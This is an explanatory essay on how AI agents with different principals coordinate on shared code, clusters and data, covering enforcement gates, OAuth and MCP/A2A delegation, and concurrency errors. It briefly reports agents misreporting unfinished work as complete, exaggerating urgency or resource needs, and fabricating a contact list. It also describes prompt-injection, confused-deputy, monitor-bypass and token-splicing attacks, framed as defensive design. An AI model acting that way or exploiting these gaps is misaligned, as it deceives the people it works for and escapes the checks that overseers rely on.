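# Coordination protocols for AI agents that share infrastructure, and the guarantees they can give

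## What agents share and what a guarantee to others consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it has finished its task. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents with different principals now work on the same code, machines and data, and people who depend on those systems need reason to expect that one agent will not undo another's work, exceed its authority or leave changes that nobody can trace. Coordination protocols provide this through rules about who may do what, in which order, and what must be recorded. How far people can rely on these rules depends largely on whether software enforces them or agents are simply trusted to follow them.

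The model produces only text. A surrounding program turns parts of that text into tool calls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. A tool call is a structured request through which the agent reads or changes something outside its own context, such as a request to write specific lines to a file. Where several agents divide a job, an orchestrator assigns the tasks, starts the agents and passes results between them. An orchestrator is also software, and may contain its own language model.

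Shared infrastructure means any system that more than one agent can read or change. Code repositories are the most common example. Others include clusters (groups of machines that run a company's services), databases, calendars, shared documents, outside services such as a payment provider, and a daily allowance of paid requests that one agent can use up for all the others. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that the actions of one agent in such a setting become the observations of another, even if the agents exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. When it told a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list,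 that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

In September 2026, OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they worked for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and write to other agents in their group, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They sent 2.7 million messages on the problem, or between eight and nine a second, which is too fast for anyone to supervise by reading them. All these agents had a single owner, which makes their case easier in that respect than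 one where two agents' principals have different plans for the same machine.

### Two agents on one deployment system

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) specifies a protocol for agents that serve different principals, and starts from a small example. Alice's agent sets out to fix a security bug in two files of a repository while Bob's agent reorganises the same two files and a third. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, and no orchestrator has authority over both.

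A slightly larger version includes running services as well as code. Suppose an online shop's deployment system consists of a repository, a cluster, a database of customer orders, and a release service, which is an ordinary program that puts new versions of the shop's software on the cluster. Ines leads the payments team, and her agent must correct a mistake in how the checkout service calculates refunds and release the new version. Viktor leads the platform team, and his agent must move every service to a new database library and restart it. Both agents need to write to deploy.yaml, the file that lists the version and settings that each service runs with. Ines and Viktor answer to the same head of engineering, but neither can give orders to the other's agent. The shop's card processor, a separate company, also has an agent, which queries the checkout service about disputed refunds.

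### What a guarantee has to state

A trust guarantee states a property of the shared system that others may rely on and the assumptions under which that property holds. "The deployment system is secure" does not qualify, because nobody could tell when it had failed. A usable guarantee specifies who relies on it, what property it guarantees, which failures it allows for, and what enforces it.

Viktor, for example, may rely on the promise that no agent will replace a version of deploy.yaml that it has not read. The promise allows for agents that err or crash, but assumes that the release service runs correctly. The service enforces the promise by comparing the version on which an agent based its change with the current version, and refusing the change if the two differ. Viktor can't tell what is guaranteed unless he knows what is promised, which failures the promise allows for, and how it is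 enforced. If an agent can also write to the cluster directly, it can bypass the comparison, and the promise no longer holds.

The answer about failures is the easiest of the four to leave vague. Four assumptions about failures cover most of what agent protocols have to handle.

| Failure | In the shop's deployment system | What a guarantee can still count on |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Ines's agent misreads the refund rule and prepares wrong code | Tests and reviews, since nothing in the agent's conduct works against them |
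| Crash | Viktor's agent stops after restarting half the services | Records of what it had finished, from which another agent can continue or reverse the work |
| Compromised agent | A bug report contains hidden instructions to copy the orders database, and the model follows them (prompt injection) | Only limits that lie outside the agent, because it may now issue any tool call that its credentials allow |
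| Self-interested agent | Viktor's agent marks each of its tasks as urgent to move up the queue | Claims that others can check; permissions do not help, since every call was allowed |

Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can develop a self-interested strategy while it runs, without its principal having specified it or even being aware of it. Their examples are an agent that reports an unfinished job as complete and one that overstates its need for a shared resource. The evidence they cite for such behavior comes from simulations, and it is much less clear how often it happens between deployed agents. But a queue that accepts every claim of urgency clearly rewards agents for exaggerating.

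A guarantee that holds under one of these assumptions may fail under another. For example, restarting an agent from its last saved state is a sound way to recover from a crash, but after a compromise it may restore the attacker's instructions.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort the properties that a system can promise into two classes. A safety property holds that something bad never happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as the set of runs that have it. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can help:

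if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

P is a liveness property if no beginning, however bad, puts it out of reach:

for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"No version of the checkout service reaches customers before it has passed its tests" is a safety property, because once an untested version has gone live, nothing later can undo the breach. "Every approved release eventually goes live" is a liveness property, because a release may still go live however long it has waited. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A requirement such as "approved releases go live, and only after their tests" can therefore always be split into a part about prevention and a part about progress.

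The split matters because prevention is the part that a gate can deliver. An enforcement point is ordinary, non-AI code through which every action must pass and which can refuse it; the shop's release service is one, provided that nothing else can change the cluster. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule, and showed that such monitors can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Access control falls within their reach. Availability, in the sense that nobody waits forever for a resource, falls outside it, unless the rule names a maximum wait. With a limit of thirty minutes, the thirty-first minute is a definite breach that code can detect, although a gate that can only refuse still cannot make the release happen. (Monitors that can also insert or suppress single actions can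 enforce somewhat more.)

Secrecy is even harder to enforce, because whether a message reveals something about the orders database depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the data had been different. Nobody can determine that by inspecting a single run, so a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also forbids much that isn't a leak. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending anything after reading a file.

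Strict rules make it harder for agents to finish their work. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An action that passes through several enforcement points must satisfy the rules of all of them, so each added point strengthens prevention but leaves fewer ways to finish the work. If the release service refuses every change to deploy.yaml while any other agent has the file open, and some other agent always does, the rule prevents lost work but also blocks every release.

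### One owner, several teams, strangers

Which guarantees matter most depends on who the agents' principals are to one another.

Where one owner runs all the agents, as in OpenAI's mathematical work, that owner can settle any conflict between them and see every log. The common failures are honest mistakes and crashes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Such an owner most needs guarantees about the work itself: no agent silently overwrites another's result, somebody picks up a crashed agent's task, and an error in an early step does not pass unchecked through all the later ones. The agents can still be compromised, since they read web pages and emails that other people wrote.

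The shop's two agents belong to one organisation and serve different teams. Qian and colleagues class this as a multi-principal case, and for the daily work they are right, because Ines and Viktor can disagree and neither can overrule the other. Reid and colleagues would class it under "singular governance", since one company controls all the agents and the systems they use. The company can oblige every agent to go through the same release service, which strangers could not do to each other. But it also needs that service to settle questions that a sole owner seldom asks, such as whether an agent may change another team's settings, on whose authority it acted, and who decides when two approved tasks collide. Limits on authority and a record that leads back to a person therefore come first here. If both agents log in through one shared service account, the log will show that the account restarted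 checkout but not for whom.

Some agents with no prior relationship meet under rules they have accepted in advance, as on a marketplace, while others meet on the open internet with no common rules. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate tiers of governance. In both cases, each side sees little of the other. A2A, a widely used protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another, hides their internal plans, tools and prompts by design. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) says this appeals to companies that want to keep their methods private, and adds that production use will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees. An A2A agent does publish an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these are the agent's own claims and that nobody vouches for them.

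Actions are also harder to undo between strangers. Once the shop has paid a refund at the processor's request, it cannot take the money back on its own, and any recourse through contracts and courts is slow. The most important guarantees are therefore a limit on the damage a single exchange can do and evidence that each side can check without trusting the other. The British research agency ARIA runs a programme on this kind of verification called Scaling Trust. There is still little evidence that shared records help. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a working prototype that turns agents' conversations into signed records that all parties can read. Its developers measured no benefit from the sharing, and they narrowed their hypothesis to participants inside one trust boundary who join late or recover from an interruption.

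A system can also move from one setting to another without its owner deciding to move it. If a customer sends an agent to the shop's help desk, the shop is dealing with a stranger's agent under controls it designed for people.

### The model proposes, code enforces

Ines could write into her agent's instructions that it must never touch another team's settings, and most of the time the model would comply. But Viktor would have little to rely on. He may never have seen the instructions, and the same instructions can produce different outputs on different runs. The model also reads them in the same stream of text as bug reports and web pages, so anyone who can write a bug report can write text that competes with them. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even though the prompt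 explicitly told them to protect it. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But a lower failure rate still leaves some failures, and it is measured only on the cases somebody thought to test, while an attacker will look for others.

Alternatively, the model can propose actions and ordinary code can decide whether they take effect. Control engineers use the same arrangement for machinery. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. In these systems, every output of the model passes through a safety filter before it takes effect, and if a call to the model times out, the controller keeps the last valid setting. When a controller responds smoothly to its settings, a small error by the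 model causes only a small disturbance. But one wrong character in deploy.yaml can take down the checkout service, so the release service has to accept or refuse each change as a whole.

In computer security, such a gate has long been called a reference monitor. A good one meets three conditions: every access must go through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these conditions to agents. A second language model that judges the first one's actions does badly on the third condition.

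The condition that every access must go through the gate is easy to break by accident. If the shop checks only tool calls, Ines's agent can write a script, run it with a permitted call, and let the script contact the cluster. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor at the edge of the agent's sandbox, where an effect looks the same whether it comes from a tool call or a script. MPAC's coordinator, the program that puts all changes to shared state in order, has to prevent a subtler bypass. It blocks changes to files under unresolved dispute. If it relied on the optional field that links a change to its declared plan, an agent could escape the block by leaving the field out. The coordinator therefore checks which files the change affects, and Qian and colleagues wrote tests that attempt this evasion.

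MPAC's coordinator cannot fully enforce its rules by itself. In one of its two modes, agents change the shared state first and report afterwards. In the other, they wait for authorisation but then make the change themselves, so an agent with its own write access to the repository could skip the request. Agents must also make no changes while the coordinator is down, but the coordinator can only check this later. The guarantee becomes firm when the repository rejects any write that the coordinator has not approved.

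A firm gate can give a guarantee that does not depend on the model's obedience. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a result of this type, and the proof was checked by computer. Its monitor permanently withdraws the tools that injected instructions could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, much like Schneider's ban on sending after reading. Under this rule, any leak from the agent would also occur with a model that never obeys untrusted content. The theorem covers every model behaviour within a stated class, in which each injection amounts to a single call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Viktor can read those conditions and judge whether they fit his case, which he cannot do with a prompt.

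Code can enforce only what someone has written as a test. If Ines's agent corrects the refund rule while Viktor's new library changes how the database rounds amounts, both releases may pass every check and customers may still receive the wrong sums. Good instructions and capable models remain the main defence against such errors. They also help with liveness, since an agent that proposes acceptable changes has fewer of them refused and finishes sooner.

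## Identifying agents and passing on authority

A release service must check which agent is calling, whom it is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do before letting it change a deployment file such as deploy.yaml. If all of a team's agents share one password, the service can't determine any of this from the password. Giving each agent its own key identifies the agent, but not the person it is acting for.

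Agents now make many of their external calls through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases and file stores, and A2A connects agents to other agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's development kits at over 400 million a month. Both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. So does agentgateway, a program that sits between agents and the services they call and can apply a company's rules to each call. Trent (2026) points out in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that a common message format does not by itself carry the user's identity from one system to the next, so companies have to arrange that themselves.

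### A call from an agent to a tool

Suppose the release service offers its functions through an MCP server, a program that receives tool calls in the protocol's format. MCP relies on OAuth 2.1, a standard through which a person can let a program use an account without giving it the password. An authorization server, often the company's login system, issues the program an access token, a string that the program attaches to its requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) sets out what happens when Ines's agent calls the release service for the first time:

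1. The agent sends its request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the error code 401 and replies with the address of a document about itself. It can also name the permissions that the request needs. OAuth calls these scopes, and "release:read" might be one.
2. The agent's software reads the document, finds out which authorization server is responsible, and looks up how to contact it.
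3. The software identifies itself to the authorization server. If nobody has registered it there, it can give a web address where its developer has published its details.
4. A browser window opens, and Ines logs in and approves the scopes. The software's request also states where it will use the token, in this case at the release service.
5. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, and the software trades it for an access token. For the trade it must present a secret that it created in step 4, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it.
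6. The agent repeats its tool call with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request as well.
7. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for use at this server.

The last check matters because anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. Suppose Ines's agent also uses a calendar tool that an outside firm runs. If the release service accepted any valid token from the shop's login system, the firm could release software with the token it received from the agent. With the check, the release service rejects that token because it lists the calendar as its audience, meaning the service it is intended for. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing a caller's token on to another service. A server that needs data from another service must obtain a separate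 token for that purpose.

These rules apply only to those who adopt them, and authorization is optional in MCP. Tools that run on the same machine as the agent take their credentials from that machine's settings. *IETF AIMS*, by IAMDevBox, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis counted published programs, many of which may have few users, so these percentages are weak evidence of the share of calls that OAuth protects. Still, a company that connects its agents to an MCP server cannot assume that the seven steps take place.

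Permissions also tend to grow. If Ines's agent later tries to publish a release, the MCP server can refuse with a 403 error that names the missing scope. The agent's software is then supposed to request the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, to keep the access it still needs. By the end of the day, the agent may hold a token that covers everything it has done since the morning. The login system can counter this by issuing tokens that expire quickly and by refusing some combinations of scopes.

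In the July 2026 version of MCP, each tool call includes the tool's name in a header, as an example in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows. A gateway can therefore apply a rule such as "Ines's agent may call read_release but not publish_release" without interpreting free text.

### A request from one agent to another

An agent that calls another agent has much less information about what will happen. For example, the card processor's agent may ask the shop's refund agent why a customer received €40 instead of €60. Because A2A hides the refund agent's inner workings, the processor's agent gets only an agent card, a task number, and the states the task passes through, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

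The processor's agent first fetches the refund agent's card from a standard address on the shop's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the accepted ways of logging in. An attacker could divert requests by publishing a copy of the card with only the address changed, which Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls shadowing. Version 1.0 of the protocol, released in March 2026, therefore specifies exactly how to sign a card. The shop's software first puts the card's fields in a set order and removes optional spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs these bytes with a private key. The processor's software rebuilds the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature stays with the card, AG2 notes, even after someone has stored it or passed it through a registry, whereas encrypting the connection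 would protect the card only on its way from the website.

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved this exact text. A fraudster can sign a card with his own key, so the processor still has to decide whether the key belongs to the shop and whether to deal with the shop at all. Signed text can still be unsafe to read, because the card's descriptions enter the context of the processor's model and can contain hidden instructions.

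If the card is valid, the processor's agent obtains a token by one of the methods listed on the card and sends its question with the token attached. The shop's agent opens a task, gives it a number and reports its state as submitted, then working, then completed, or as rejected if it declines the job. The processor's agent can ask about the task later, but the shop's agent must check the caller's permission each time rather than accept the number alone. It should also give the same reply for a task the caller may not see as for one that does not exist, so that an outsider cannot try out numbers to learn which tasks the shop is handling.

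Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. If the refund agent needs the customer's full order history, it can move the task to a state called "authorization required" and explain why. If the calling agent is working on a task for someone else, it can put its own task into the same state, so the request travels up the chain until it reaches a person. Ghumare advises sending any credentials granted through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read credentials sent in the messages.

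According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), which describes one project's identity software for agents, A2A does not define what the person's "yes" permits, how long that permission lasts or how anyone can withdraw it. The protocol only forbids an agent to treat the state itself as permission, or to assume that permission for one step covers later messages in the same task.

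A request in A2A also has no field for the operation the caller wants. The refund agent has to infer it from the text of the message, so a gateway in front of the agent has no operation name to check against its rules. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which callers declare the operation, for example "read one refund". The declaration would have to limit the caller's existing authority, never add to it. If the refund agent treated it as proof of permission, a caller could gain any authority by declaring it.

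### A delegation chain with concrete permissions

The same principle can govern a whole delegation chain, so that each link may restrict authority but never add to it. Suppose Ines asks her planning agent to find out how many refunds were wrong in November. The planning agent starts a sub-agent, the refund reader, to collect the records from the shop's storage service.

| Party | May read | May write | Until |
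|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | All refund and order records | Refund reports | She leaves the payments team |
| Planning agent | All refund records | Refund reports | 18:00 today |
| Refund reader | Refund records for November | Nothing | Ten minutes from now |

Write P₀ for the set of actions that Ines may take, P₁ for those of the planning agent on her behalf, and P₂ for those of the refund reader. Whenever a party passes work on, the authorization server compares the permissions requested for the next party, R, with those that the current party holds, and grants only what appears in both:

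Pₖ₊₁ = Rₖ₊₁ ∩ Pₖ, and therefore P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

If the refund reader asks for November's refunds and all order records, it gets only the refunds, because the planning agent had no access to order records to pass on. A stricter server would refuse the whole request. Either way, Ines has to consider only what she grants to the planning agent, because no later agent in the chain can do more on her behalf.

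The rule limits what each agent may do, but not the combined total. If the planning agent may pay out up to €500 and starts ten sub-agents with the same limit, each delegation satisfies the rule and the shop can still lose €5,000. Capping the total requires a shared counter that some service checks before every payment.

Most systems that pass on authority in this way use a procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The planning agent calls the refund reader with a token that stands for Ines and shows the planning agent as acting for her. The refund reader sends this token to the authorization server, together with a credential of its own, and asks for a new token for the storage service. If the server agrees, the new token contains roughly the following:

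```
issuer:    the shop's login system
audience:  storage service
subject:   Ines
scope:     read refunds for November
expires:   in ten minutes
actor:     refund reader
             previous actor: planning agent
```

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the token identifies Ines and the agent separately. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Ines and the storage service cannot detect that an agent is calling. Impersonation works with older systems that recognise only people, but the log will record the agent's reads as Ines's own.

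The standard lets the authorization server decide whether to make the new token narrower than the old one. AGNTCY lists narrowing at every step as an unfinished part of its own design. Comparing scopes is also difficult because each service decides what its scopes mean. The authorization server can recognize "November refunds" as part of "all refunds" only if someone has configured it to. A token for several services also grants every scope at every one of them. If the refund reader requested a single token to read from storage and write to the team's chat, it could also write to storage. Separate tokens for the two services avoid this.

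### What the storage service can verify after two hops

When the refund reader presents its token, the storage service can check the login system's signature, the audience, the expiry time and the scope. The token also shows that the login system accepted the refund reader as acting for Ines. But unless the token is tied to a key that the caller must prove it holds, the service cannot rule out that someone else is using a stolen token in the refund reader's place.

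The service cannot check that the planning agent gave the refund reader this job, or that Ines wanted anything of the kind. Under the standard, services therefore base their decisions on the main contents of the token and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". Exchanging a token also creates no lasting link between the old one and the new one, so if Ines cancels the planning agent's access a minute later, the refund reader's token may keep working until it expires. This is a good reason to let it expire after ten minutes.

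*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an anonymous note from February 2026 written with the help of AI models, describes how a compromised agent could exploit the gap. In the shop's case, an attacker who controls the planning agent would obtain a credential of Viktor's migration agent, perhaps from a shared log, and submit it together with Ines's token. Both are genuine, so the authorization server would issue a properly signed token showing that Ines's planning agent passed work to Viktor's migration agent, although nobody delegated that work.

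The note argues from the text of the standard and does not demonstrate the attack on a working system. A careful authorization server would also refuse many such requests. The standard offers an optional field that lists who may act for a token's subject. If the list for Ines contains only the planning agent and the refund reader, the exchange fails unless the attacker controls one of them. But the note is right that companies use the history for more than information. Anyone who investigates an incident will use it to find out who was responsible, and a false history would lead them to the wrong team.

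*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to verify the chain of agents through which authority has passed. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Companies could choose between two versions. In the simpler one, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the stronger one, each agent also signs its own step, and a running cryptographic summary ties that step to those before it, so an attacker would need the signing keys of all the agents in a false chain. Companies could also limit how much of the chain each service sees, because the list of agents may reveal how a company works, but a service that bases its decisions on the chain would need to see it. The proposal is still a draft, and its June version expires on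 17 December 2026.

Many systems lose the user's identity before any of this matters. Trent observes that when one agent hands work to another and that agent calls a tool, the tool often receives only the credentials of a shared service account. He distinguishes four ways a gateway can pass on a call. It can use its own credentials, which hides the user's identity. It can forward the user's token unchanged, which MCP forbids. It can add a header with the user's name, but a service that cannot verify the header has to trust it. Or it can exchange the token, as the refund reader did. Trent recommends exchanging it for a token that names both the user and the agent, and suggests that buyers ask a gateway's vendor to show them the token the gateway sends.

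### The confused deputy

A gateway or agent that uses its own credentials also creates an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program with wide permissions into doing something that person isn't allowed to do.

Suppose the developers of the refund reader skipped the token exchange and gave it a storage account that can read every record. A customer then files a bug report with a hidden instruction to fetch the order histories of all customers. The planning agent reads the report and follows the instruction. It cannot open order records itself, so it asks the refund reader for them. The refund reader uses its own account, so the storage service allows the request, and the order histories go back to the planning agent, which had no right to them. No program broke a rule that the storage service could check, because the service checked only the refund reader's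 permissions and not whether the planning agent had the authority to request the records.

With an exchanged token, the same request fails. The refund reader can present only the authority Ines passed on through the planning agent, which does not cover order records. This holds even if the instruction fools both agents. But the attacker can still reach any record the chain legitimately covers, here the November refunds, and may be able to send those records out if the planning agent has a tool for that.

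The problem can also arise while permission is being granted. Some MCP servers connect many programs to an outside service under a single fixed identity. If Ines has already approved that identity, the service might not ask her again when an attacker's program connects through the same server. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such a server to ask for the user's consent separately for each program that registers with it.

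### Rival ways to identify an agent

Token exchange works best when both sides accept the same authorization server. The shop's two teams do, but the card processor has its own. Several groups are working on ways for agents to identify themselves to systems that use a different authorization server, and they disagree about who should vouch for an agent.

One approach extends the login systems companies already have. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to combine existing standards and proposes no new protocol. It treats an agent like any other program a company runs. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version of the draft gives each agent exactly one identifier, backs it with cryptographic credentials, and rejects fixed keys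 for identifying agents. An IETF working group is now developing the draft under the name AIMS.

Other proposals go further, and even specialists find them hard to tell apart. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. McGuinness's draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) addresses the narrower problem that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to record which agent is acting for whom.

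A second camp wants to do without a shared login system. It builds on two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A decentralised identifier is a name whose owner can prove control of it with a cryptographic key, without a central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone or something, which others can check without contacting the signer. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which the identity company Vouched donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, uses both. Under KYA-OS, Ines would sign a credential stating that her agent may read refunds for November, and the processor could verify it even if the two companies had never exchanged keys or accounts. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) defines three levels, the lowest of which accepts ordinary login tokens.

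Credentials can also cover facts that a login system does not record. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) argues for using them to show qualifications and regulatory status, which an independent body would certify. The processor might show, for instance, that a regulator has licensed it. But the shop would still have to decide which regulators' signatures to accept, because verifying a credential shows who issued it, not whether the issuer can be trusted, as AGNTCY says of its own agent badges. The two camps can overlap, since AGNTCY's software can take an agent's identity from a company's existing login system and publish it as a verifiable credential.

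An IETF group is developing Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare promotes, to let automated programs prove to websites who they are (Flanagan, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, 2026). The program signs its web requests, and the site checks the signature with a public key. A shop could use this to admit a known company's shopping agent and block an imitation, but the shop would not learn which customer sent the agent or how much the agent may spend.

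| Approach | Which agent is calling | For whom | With what permission | What the receiver must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes, as scopes | The authorization server |
| KYA-OS above its lowest level | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a signed credential | Whoever issued the credential |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | No | The key of the agent's operator |

Web Bot Auth addresses the fewest questions of these approaches, but it is the most widely used of the dedicated identity efforts. It led them on downloads in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), which compared public data on software downloads, development activity and popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub as of 19 November 2026. Edwards found that A2A has largely become the standard for communication between agents and MCP for access to tools, while identity and delegation have many competing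 approaches and no clear winner. Developers often did not use the specifications that were heavily publicized.

Edwards runs two companies that sell identity products, Authrty and cheqd. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which published a summary of his comparison, promotes decentralised identifiers and credentials. A finding that the identity market is still open suits them both. Web Bot Auth's lead is more believable because it goes against their interests, as Web Bot Auth uses neither technology. Downloads are a rough measure in any case, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and a download does not show that anyone relies on the software to decide what an agent may do.

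The shop's choice is easier than the number of proposals suggests. Ines's and Viktor's agents can use the company's own login system and token exchange today. The shop can register the card processor as a partner and give its agent narrow scopes, which is laborious but works for a handful of partners. The newer approaches would help most with agents from thousands of companies that the shop has never dealt with.

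### Valid permission does not make actions compatible

A valid identity shows who acted and with what permission, but not whether the action was wise. If Ines's agent misunderstands the refund rule and releases the wrong code, its token is still valid and the log correctly records Ines, the agent and the scope. Prasad and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of what agents send each other from their proposal, and no other identity scheme can establish it either.

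A valid token also doesn't show that two permitted actions are compatible. Ines's agent and Viktor's agent may both hold valid tokens to write to deploy.yaml. Both read the file at 10:00. Ines's agent saves a version with a corrected refund rule at 10:04, and Viktor's agent overwrites it at 10:06 with a version based on the 10:00 text. A release service that checks only tokens will accept both writes, and the next release will lack the correction.

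## How agents working at the same time corrupt shared state

The refund correction disappeared from deploy.yaml through what database engineers call a lost update, an error they have studied since the 1970s. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same error among AI agents, along with some close relatives. In a stale read, an agent acts on something that has changed since it looked. In a stale correction, a change of plan comes too late for an agent that is already carrying out the old plan. In the shop, these errors could unfold as follows:

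| Time | Lost update | Stale read | Late correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both agents read deploy.yaml | Ines's agent reads the database library and starts writing code that calls its function get_rate | Viktor's agent tells two helper agents to restart every service |
| 10:04 | Ines's agent saves the corrected refund rule | Viktor's agent renames get_rate to fetch_rate | A monitoring agent replies that checkout must stay up until noon |
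| 10:06 | Viktor's agent saves a version based on the 10:00 text | Ines's agent saves code that calls get_rate | A helper that has not read the reply restarts checkout |
| Result | The correction is gone | Checkout calls a function that no longer exists | Customers cannot pay |

The late correction is like the other two cases because a mailbox is also shared state. Sending a message writes to the mailbox, and the helper acted on what it had read there before the correction arrived.

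Every agent in the table could have checked its work against what it had read and found no mistake. A more capable model would not have helped much, because the shared state changed after the agent read it. An agent can read the state again just before saving, but the state can still change between that read and the save.

Ordinary programs face the same danger, but only briefly. Yang and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning often takes seconds or minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that the file changes between a task's read and its write is 1 − e^(−t/10), where t is the gap in minutes. That chance is about 1 in 60,000 for a program that writes ten milliseconds after reading, and 39% for an agent that takes five minutes.

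### When a concurrent run counts as correct

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, describe each task by its footprint, meaning the set of items it reads, R, and the set it writes, W. Tasks A and B conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them writes it:

W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) ≠ ∅, or W(B) ∩ R(A) ≠ ∅.

Conflicts are normal and often harmless. The standard test of whether they did any damage is serializability: a run is serializable if it ends as though the tasks had run one after another in some order. Engineers can check this with a precedence graph:

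1. Draw one node for each task.
2. Wherever two tasks touched the same item and at least one wrote it, draw an arrow from the task that touched it earlier to the task that touched it later.
3. Look for a loop. If there is none, the run is serializable, and any order that follows the arrows is an equivalent one.

In the lost update, Ines's agent read deploy.yaml before Viktor's agent wrote it, so one arrow runs from Ines's task to Viktor's. Viktor's agent also read the file before Ines's agent wrote it, so another arrow runs back. That makes a loop, and indeed neither order would have lost the correction, because whichever agent went later would have seen the other's change. (The test is slightly too strict, as a few harmless runs also contain loops.)

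Whether the run with the stale read passes the test depends on what counts as a read. Ines's agent read the library before Viktor's agent changed it, which gives one arrow. If that is the only arrow, the run passes, because it looks as if Ines's agent finished first and Viktor's agent then broke her code by itself. But Viktor's agent, like any careful agent, searched for callers before renaming the function, and found none. Ines's new code would have changed the result of that search, so the search is a read that came before her write, and this second arrow completes the loop. Mraz and colleagues therefore suggest treating searches as reads. They give a similar example, known as write skew, in which one agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it while another sees the definition and adds a reference. The agents edit different files, so the error doesn't show until the program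 runs.

Serializability guarantees only that running tasks at the same time gives the same result as running them one at a time in some order. It doesn't show that either agent's code is correct. Mraz and colleagues doubt that full serializability suits agents, whose tasks run for a long time and start further tasks inside them. They instead require every pair of conflicting tasks to be ordered. If "ordered" means that one task finishes before the other starts, serializability still follows, because running all the tasks one at a time, in order of their start times, would give the same result.

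### Locking and validation

Databases have two main ways to keep loops out of the graph. Two-phase locking makes tasks wait:

1. Before reading an item, a task takes a shared lock on it, which other readers may hold as well.
2. Before writing an item, it takes an exclusive lock, which nobody else may hold.
3. If another task holds a lock that rules this out, the task waits.
4. Once the task has released any lock, it may not take another. In practice most systems keep all locks until the task ends.

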